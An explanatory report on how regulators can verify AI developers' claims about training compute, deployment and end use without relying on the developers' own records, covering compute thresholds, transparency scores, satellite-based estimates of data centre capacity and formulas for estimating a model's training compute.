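# Verifying AI compute, deployment and end use without relying on developers' records

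## What has to be verified, and where developers' records fall short

Laws on advanced AI increasingly depend on facts that the developer knows first and best: how much computing went into a model, how the company runs it, and what customers do with it. The European Union and California, for example, both attach legal duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. An agency that enforces such a law often has to judge a company's compliance from an incomplete file. The file might hold a model card (the developer's public description of a model) with no figure for computing, a safety report on an earlier version, and a letter in which the company's lawyers assert that the new model falls below the legal threshold. Such a file contains no evidence for or against the lawyers' claim other than the company's word.

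Verification means checking a claim about an AI system against evidence that the party making the claim does not control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it more loosely as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The brief adds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks, which the stricter definition requires. Logs, model cards, safety reports and declarations that the developer produced are developer records, so reading them, however carefully, is not enough to verify a claim.

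Three kinds of fact matter, and each can be put as a claim that evidence could show to be false.

- **Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. A checkable claim: "This model took less than 10^26 operations to train."
- **Deployment practice** covers which model the company serves, to whom and with which safeguards, including use inside the company. A checkable claim: "Since 1 March, every paying customer has received the version that passed the safety tests, with the filter for biological weapons switched on."
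- **End use** is what a customer or other downstream party does with the system. A checkable claim: "This hospital group uses the model to draft letters and does not use it to rank patients for treatment."

The compute claim comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan made it in December 2026, as chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, about most of the Claude models the company had released that year. It concerns a finished event, so the correct answer no longer changes. Deployment can change overnight, so a test on one day proves little about deployment a few days later. End use is hard to verify for a different reason, which is that the developer may not know how its models are being used.

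### Why regulators count operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP is a total, and people often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. At the same rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice, because no training run keeps its chips at top speed.

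A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets one at 10^26 FLOP, as did a US executive order of October 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Rules set thresholds on training compute rather than on how dangerous a model is, mostly because nobody can measure danger early and easily. Heim and Koessler argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. A company cannot easily cut compute to dodge a rule without ending up with a weaker model, but it might well tune its score on a particular benchmark. The threshold also spares small firms, since compute costs money. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for 10^25 operations cost about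 $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million.

Heim and Koessler's remaining reason, that outsiders can check compute without learning the developer's secrets, matters most for verification. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without needing to see the model or its data. In 2024 such checking was more a hope than a result, and Heim and Koessler write only that measurements would "ideally" be open to outside verification. But it has a physical basis. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that large-scale training needs big clusters of chips in data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

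Before an agency can check how much computation went into training a model, it has to decide which stages of training count. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text (pre-training) and then improve it in later stages (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning, the main form of later training they had in view, usually added around 1%, and re-measuring every adjusted version would be a burden. A recital of the EU AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and even the computation spent on generating synthetic training data. The choice mattered less when the later stages were small. Kaplan now describes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks, as the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two honest people could therefore report different totals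 for the same model. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure does include post-training. Without that detail, nobody could have compared the figure with a legal limit.

### What developers put on record

The most systematic measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score the companies that build large general-purpose models each year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and most recent edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. Seven companies filed their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public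 documents. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the results or add information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Part of the drop reflects changes to the index rather than growing secrecy. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and deliberately made several stricter. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four scored below the average. But some of the drop does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published a training compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, although the change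 of criteria must explain part of that too.

The pattern across topics is more reliable than the trend, and it is worse news for a regulator. On average, companies earned 26% of the available points on compute, 25% on usage data and 29% on the model's impact after release. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute of the final training run. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine compute indicators. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models that outside estimates rank as most compute-intensive disclose the least, so the public record is thinnest for the models to which a compute threshold is most likely to apply. Every company publishes a list of permitted and prohibited uses, but none publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

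Two features of the index limit what an agency can learn from it. It covers only public information, and a regulator may hold confidential filings that contain more. It also rewards disclosure whether or not the disclosure is true, so IBM's score of 95 shows that IBM published a great deal, but not whether anyone checked it. A company can even earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it, and that name may be more useful to an investigator than the missing information.

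### Missing, partial and false records

A record can be absent, incomplete or wrong, and the remedy differs in each case.

When a record is missing, the agency needs to know whether the developer is withholding it or never had it. IBM and Writer, for instance, reported to the index that they lack information from the businesses that deploy their models. Pressing them harder would achieve little, so the agency would need to ask the deployers. A training run that appears in no record at all is harder to detect, because there is no entry to question. An agency can find it only by comparing totals. If the declared work adds up to far fewer chip-hours than a data centre could have delivered, the difference needs explaining. This method is called compute accounting.

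A **partial** record may still let an agency calculate an upper limit on compute. DeepSeek did not disclose the compute of its final training run, but it did disclose the hardware and the duration. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the running time gives a ceiling. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the agency can close the question without another document. If it is above, the agency at least learns how much the missing detail matters. Kaplan's statement is partial in another way, because it covers only "most" Claude models of 2026. As a reply beneath backslashN's post points out, the largest ones could still have used more than 10^26, so the statement cannot settle the question for any particular model.

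If a record is false, whether by mistake or deception, asking for more records may make things worse, because forged logs can be complete and consistent with one another. An inspector can instead compare the record with something the developer could not edit, or repeat the work. For example, the inspector might re-run a random segment of the declared training run on a trusted machine to see whether the results match, a technique known as recomputation.

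These checks cannot replace one another. Suppose a company runs ten large training jobs and submits truthful logs for nine. Recomputation will confirm all nine logs, but the agency will still miss the tenth job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole scheme around this problem. Under the scheme, verifiers must confirm both that declared uses of computing are what the developer claims and that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. The scheme was designed for rival states and clusters of thousands of chips running for months, but the same logic applies equally to a domestic regulator and a single company. At the outset the agency rarely knows which kind of gap it is facing, because a blank entry in a form is compatible with all of them.

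### Degrees of independence

Evidence from beyond the developer's files varies in how much it depends on the developer, and there is usually a price for independence.

**Outside evidence** is whatever an agency can gather without the developer's help, such as satellite images of a data centre, building permits, tests of a public product, or an account from a former employee. The developer cannot alter a satellite image, but it can hide equipment under a roof. The images also lack detail. An analyst can estimate a data centre's capacity from visible cooling equipment and a substation, but cannot tell what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information among the less robust supplements to their main methods.

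**Counterparty records** belong to firms that deal with the developer, such as chip sellers, cloud providers, utilities and lenders. They are more precise because one firm had to invoice the other. To falify them, the developer would need the other firm's help or have to deceive it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government before a large training run and the cloud provider confirms the notification before releasing the chips. It compares this to banks checking the identity of their customers. The comparison does not hold when the developer is its own cloud provider. Nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed who supplied their computing, and seven of those nine named a cluster of their own. For those seven, an agency would need records from whoever sold them the chips or the electricity.

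The most detailed evidence comes from **measurements on the developer's premises under the verifier's control**. Examples are a power meter that registers tampering, a device that intercepts traffic between chips, and recomputation on a machine that the developer cannot touch. The Board notes, however, that power and bandwidth meters cannot show what is being computed, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe still have to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

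The most important words here are "under the verifier's control". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed outside evaluators with access to internal data comparable to what the company's own risk teams have. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between research, customers and other uses, with an independent auditor to verify the figures. Both would be large improvements on a press release, but an auditor who sits in the company's office and reads its dashboard is still reading the developer's records. The auditor relies less on the developer when they choose which records to sample or take measurements with their own equipment.

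### Meeting the rule and reducing the risk

If the agency does all this well and establishes that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP, it has shown that the company stayed below the limit. Baker and colleagues are explicit that, even with a robustly confirmed operation count, determining whether the limit addresses the danger requires a separate analysis.

Compute is only loosely connected to risk. Heim and Koessler note that compute correlates with loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Post-training can also raise a model's abilities by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer testing.

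Kaplan's statement shows how loosely compute tracks capability, because the models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier. A company could report its compute truthfully, an agency could confirm the report, and the model could still be among the most capable in the world. backslashN fears that dangerous systems may soon be within reach of clusters too small for anyone to monitor. That goes further than the evidence, since one developer's efficient methods do not automatically spread to everyone with a modest cluster, but backslashN is right that the compute needed is falling.

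Legislators could respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve, but the number of models to check is a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that such thresholds would capture 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A lower threshold would give verifiers more models to check and smaller clusters to find, and small clusters are much easier to miss from the air.

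## Estimating a data centre's computing capacity from outside

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a building that holds tens of thousands of them needs a lot of cooling equipment. Most of this equipment sits on the roof or beside the walls, where a satellite can photograph it. An analyst can count and measure the equipment to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw and then, more roughly, how many chips there are.

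The fullest public account of the procedure is the *Methodology* that the research group Epoch AI publishes with its open database of AI data centres. The procedure estimates a site's capacity, meaning the most computing it could do per second. Capacity limits what anyone could have trained there in a given time.

### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually begins its search for data centres with company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media posts. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers find some sites by accident, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business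 park.

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, so researchers look for three features in combination. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, are also rectangular but have no fans and stand in rows along the building. The third feature is a substation, which is almost always nearby and in the United States looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. Chinese substations are often inside their own buildings, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, substations in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors.

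Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which have ten-metre pixels, can show when a builder clears land or puts on a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Permits provide some details that the pictures don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often buy enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' combined power is a fair guide to the site's power. But at the largest AI sites, backup increasingly falls well short of the peak, so an estimate based on generators alone would be too low. Building plans and tax agreements can add the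 address, the owner and the number of planned buildings.

Plans change, however, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. Some local governments publish no permits online at all, as 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* also points out. A permit is also less independent than a photograph because the applicant supplied most of the figures, even if for another agency and purpose.

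### From fans to chips

The first calculation turns cooling equipment into power. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From a unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, the models predict how much heat it can remove. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment draws, without cooling and other extras. The division is necessary because power supplies and lights give off heat as well, so the cooling system has to cope with somewhat more than the IT power. A second formula gives the power of the whole site:

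Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

The next step goes from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

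Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for the chip alone. Server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking around the chip. IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74.

Chips differ in speed, so the final step converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance:

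Performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

One H100-equivalent is the top speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that most frontier training uses, as far as Epoch AI's researchers know. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts each. Multiplying that rating by the combined factor of 1.74 gives 1,740 watts per chip, so the site could run about 57,500 chips. If each is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

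If the researchers already know how many chips a site has, they can run the calculation backwards, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and by 1.14 to get IT power. They trust this method more than the cooling model, but seldom have the data for it.

### Omaha and Abilene

The researchers checked the first step against a permit document for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The towers' capacity is therefore about 211.7 MW (144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396), within 1% of the model's estimate.

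The match confirms how much heat the towers could remove, not how much power the computers use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates only about 79 MW of IT power for each of the site's three buildings. If that is right, treating cooling capacity as IT power would overestimate IT power by a factor of more than two and a half.

Estimating chips from power is even less certain. When nobody has disclosed the chips, the researchers infer them from estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, allowing about three months between sale and installation. At Omaha, all three buildings have the same estimated power, but the first is estimated to hold 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third, which opened in 2026, 111,000. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that Google filled the newer buildings with newer chips, which is reasonable but can't be checked by satellite.

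Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates for OpenAI. Some were direct reports and others came from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, because they judged it the most trustworthy and consistent figure. The six estimates were not all independent. Crusoe, the company that built the site, published both the site's power and its number of chips in a 2024 report, so a power estimate calculated from that number of chips still depends on Crusoe's word. 404 Media quotes similar reasoning from the database, which uses turbines that "look connected up" and earlier tweets from Elon Musk to support a figure of 110,000 working chips.

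### How large the errors are

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW. Its model matched the true cooling capacity almost exactly in the two cases where the researchers obtained it. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the errors were larger at first and the researchers then tuned it partly on the same reference data. With manufacturers' specifications alone, the model's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

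Misidentifying cooling equipment causes much larger errors than miscounting it. At Fairwater, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The absurd figure revealed the mistake, but one that led to a believable figure would be much harder to notice. The model cannot handle Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. The researchers expect that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

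An agency can often tolerate a 1.4-fold error. The European and Californian thresholds differ tenfold, and a company that reports a 30 MW site when the roof carries cooling for 300 MW is plainly wrong. The error matters when a claim falls just under a limit, and the agency then needs better evidence than a photograph.

### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation, analysed imagery of two sites. The exercise shows what a trained analyst can do with mostly free images, but it is not an independent test of the cooling model because the analyst had worked on Epoch AI's database.

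The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing a perimeter and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete. However, an image from 3 April shows large parts of the building still without foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase "steel structures". Khazna had first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026.

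At the second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, the analyst identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as big as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, and the utility later confirmed that xAI had asked for another 150 MW. The estimate from the cooling equipment, 200 to 500 MW, included the published 300 MW but was less informative because the range was wide enough to include almost any figure the company was likely to announce.

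Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As the Federation of American Scientists summarises their case, the number and type of chips and the power consumption are hard to determine from a picture. The Federation concedes that cameras cannot see chips through a roof, but replies that images can still verify visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity, and that pictures taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned. The checks at Omaha and elsewhere are evidence against Heim and Pilz on peak power. They still have a point about chips, because every chip count in the database that does not come from a company depends on an inference about who bought what. They are also right about actual consumption, since a row of fans looks much the same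 whether the computers behind it are busy or idle.

### Heat and electricity

Thermal images might help to tell a busy building from an idle one because they record heat. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, with pixels of 3.5 metres. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, its images can show when cooling systems start up, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. They can also show that only one part of a campus is drawing power when its owner calls the campus operational. These are a vendor's claims, aimed at investors. A single image also shows only one moment, although DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of SatVu satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

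An observer cannot tell from heat alone what work produced it. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes a picture that SatVu used to advertise its data centre business. The picture shows a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) considered what a government could detect if the owner was trying to hide a data centre. They thought infrared was promising for finding concealed sites, because the heat from chips is hard to mask. But they listed ways around it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

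Unlike photographs, electricity data measure a data centre's use as well as its capacity. If an agency knows how much energy reached a site over three months, it can estimate how many operations the chips could have performed. Wasil and colleagues warn that this conversion is coarse and may catch only large violations. An owner could also hide the demand by placing the data centre inside a power plant. A site with its own gas turbines, as at Abilene and Memphis, uses electricity that never crosses the public grid, so the utility's figures would understate its use even if the owner had no intention of hiding it.

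### Sites in China

Outside estimates matter most where the owner discloses little and inspectors cannot visit. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied Epoch AI's method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. That left four densely cooled buildings with a combined IT power of 286 MW.

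Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* explains, building by building, how the researchers decided which buildings were running. One satellite image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording. On 5 March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the researchers counted it as unfinished. On 12 May it had moving fans and cars parked in front, so they counted it as operational. It could have started at any time between those dates, because they had only seven high-resolution images of the campus. For another building they relied on a local government notice from September, and they expect that building to start up in December.

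Three buildings were therefore running. Cottier and Bye reduced the capacity to about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger district, and arrived at 170 MW. This adjustment removes about a quarter of the capacity, but the rate is not specific to Huawei's own halls and can't be checked with satellite images. They then used estimated sales of Huawei chips to infer about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equal to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Their 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, an almost fourfold spread that is much wider than the error on power.

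For some purposes, the width of the interval hardly matters. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity by the central estimate, and it would still be much larger at any figure within the interval. A very large training run is also possible at any of those figures. At top speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents perform 10^26 operations in about a week, and 36,000 do so in a little over two. A real run would take longer, but an agency still could not conclude from Horinger's size that a model trained there stayed below the threshold.

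Cottier and Bye think only two of the other large Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus at Wuhu and one that the company VNET runs in Ulanqab. Their ranking covers only the sites they found. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, which their firm sells, includes more than 1,000 facilities of all kinds totalling over 24 gigawatts, more than in any other country except the United States. Yet only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database were Chinese in September 2026, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*.

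### Small sites and unnamed users

At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, and by 3 December the estimate was 46%. The 90% interval for that last estimate is wide, from 30% to 79%, because the researchers also have to estimate the world total, which they do from chip sales. A site's absence from the database doesn't necessarily mean it is hidden, since the researchers start with the largest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024.

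Smaller data centres are harder to identify from outside. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. They attract less news coverage and can occupy an existing office or industrial building with no distinctive equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably identify even large data centres from imagery alone without knowing roughly where to look.

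A site much smaller than 100 MW can matter to a regulator. With the chips in the earlier example, 10 MW of IT power would support about 14,400 H100-equivalents. At top speed, they would reach 10^26 operations in about six weeks, though in practice it might take three or four months. A developer could therefore pass the Californian threshold in a building that this method would probably miss. Satellite images are good for checking a claim about a known campus and noticing a new giant one, but they cannot support a claim that no large training run took place elsewhere.

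It is also often hard to tell from outside who uses a data centre. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the parties often keep secret which sites each company uses and how much of each. The database therefore grades its attributions by confidence. It marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of Google's own site in Omaha, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips there as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance, one of the world's largest users of computing, occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data centre capacity and rents nearly all of it, so it owns few of the buildings that an analyst could photograph.

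The boundary of a site is partly a convention. Epoch AI's *data centers* can count several buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Two tenants might divide such a campus between them, or one tenant might train a single model across several campuses. An agency would need the leases and cloud contracts to find out which.

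## Estimating the compute behind a single model

An agency with the leases and cloud contracts would still know only how much computing a company had, and companies use their computing for many things at once. To compare one model with a legal threshold, analysts use two standard estimates, one starting from the chips and the other from the model.

### Two formulas

The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

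Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs.

The other estimate needs no information about hardware:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations for each parameter per token. Predicting a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. Many recent models are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the formula counts only the active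 ones.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 35% utilisation:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than five times the Californian threshold of 10^26, which the developer would reach in about 17 days using the whole site or 90 days using about 18,600 of the chips. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 would take less than two days using the whole site.

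The result moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| 30 days of training | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, at half the peak speed | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| A tenth of the chips | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| All chips at peak speed for 90 days | 1.5 × 10^27 |

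Most of these changes would individually leave the run above 10^26 operations, but several modest ones together can bring it below. For example, half the chips, running 16-bit arithmetic at 25% utilisation for 60 days, would perform only 6.4 × 10^25 operations, and the building would look the same.

The last row is the ceiling, the only figure calculated from just the site's capacity and the time available. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents could not reach 10^26 in 90 days even at peak speed, so a run that large would have needed more time or a second site. At a big site, though, the ceiling is so high that it barely narrows the estimate for any particular model.

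### What an outsider can learn about each input

The site estimates in the previous section give the number of chips, but outsiders cannot see what share of them worked on one model. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, which depend on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and a developer may not disclose which it used. Training must have ended by the release date, but that date does not establish when it began. The 35% utilisation in the example is an assumption, and an agency would need measurements inside the data centre to replace it.

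The second formula is easier to apply when the developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters. The downloaded file doesn't include the number of training tokens, so analysts need either the developer's word or a guess based on similar models. For a closed model, both numbers are usually missing.

Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database of AI models, reports that about half of the 1,102 "notable" models have no compute figure. Many of those are the newest leading models. The highest compute estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

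When a model's training compute is unpublished, analysts can try to estimate it from benchmark scores, assuming that the model took about as much compute as one with similar scores and a published compute figure. This worked better when nearly all of a model's ability came from pre-training. In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained further to reason through problems. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though both this figure and the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o are best guesses. An analyst who inferred o1's compute from its score would have greatly overestimated it.

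An analyst can also estimate compute from prices. The cost of running a model rises with its number of active parameters, so an analyst who knows what a company charges, and roughly what profit it makes, can estimate the model's size. The analyst then guesses how many tokens a developer would use for a model of that size and applies the second formula. Every step requires an assumption about how efficiently the company's chips run.

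A company's spending puts an upper limit on its compute, but for the largest developers that limit is now very loose. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for 2023. At the rental price Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the 2023 spending would have paid for at most six runs of that size. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. More than half went to research and development, which at the same price is enough for more than sixty runs of 10^26 operations, but the money could equally have gone on thousands of small experiments.

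### Kaplan's correction

Outsiders can seldom check their estimates of a closed model's training compute, because developers publish nothing to compare them with. The strongest check so far came in December 2026, when Kaplan said that most of that year's Claude models used under 10^26 operations and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

One of the people who had to think again was Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov explains the revision for the Opus 4 models, a line of large Claude models. The original guess was 3 × 10^26 operations. It assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, and the second formula gives the total:

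6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Nesov now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The new figure is about a quarter of the old one. To make the smaller model fit what Anthropic appears to earn from serving it, Nesov also had to assume that the company's chips run less efficiently, at perhaps 40% of their limits instead of 60 to 70%. The guess about number format also changed, from 8-bit to 16-bit. Outsiders could not have observed any of these things, and a different combination might fit Kaplan's statement just as well.

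Whether an error of this size matters depends on the threshold. Both of Nesov's figures are far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so an EU official could have relied on either. But the two figures fall on opposite sides of California's threshold of 10^26.

Kaplan's statement is itself a developer record, from the company whose compliance would be in question, so it is not an independent standard for grading the outsiders' estimates. Nesov's revised estimate does not corroborate the statement, since Nesov reached the new figure by assuming that Kaplan was right. The episode does show that a careful outside estimate can rest on several unobservable assumptions at once, and that one sentence from the developer was enough to change such an estimate fourfold.

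To test the claim for a particular model, an agency could ask for the inputs to both formulas. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between the two estimates among the possible checks on a declared figure. The check works only if some of the inputs come from someone other than the developer. On Nesov's new numbers, 25,000 H100s running in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation would need about 85 days. If the developer declared 85 days but the cloud provider had billed for 200, the agency could ask about the discrepancy.

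### What to count

Two people with perfect information could still disagree about a model's training compute, because they might count different things. Suppose a model took 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Other models used 2 × 10^25 to generate its synthetic training data, and the developer spent 4 × 10^25 on an earlier attempt that it abandoned. Counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, gives 7 × 10^25. Epoch AI also counts post-training but not synthetic data, which gives 9 × 10^25. The recital to the EU AI Act includes synthetic data as well, which gives 1.1 × 10^26. An estimate based on electricity use would also include the abandoned attempt, which gives 1.5 × 10^26.

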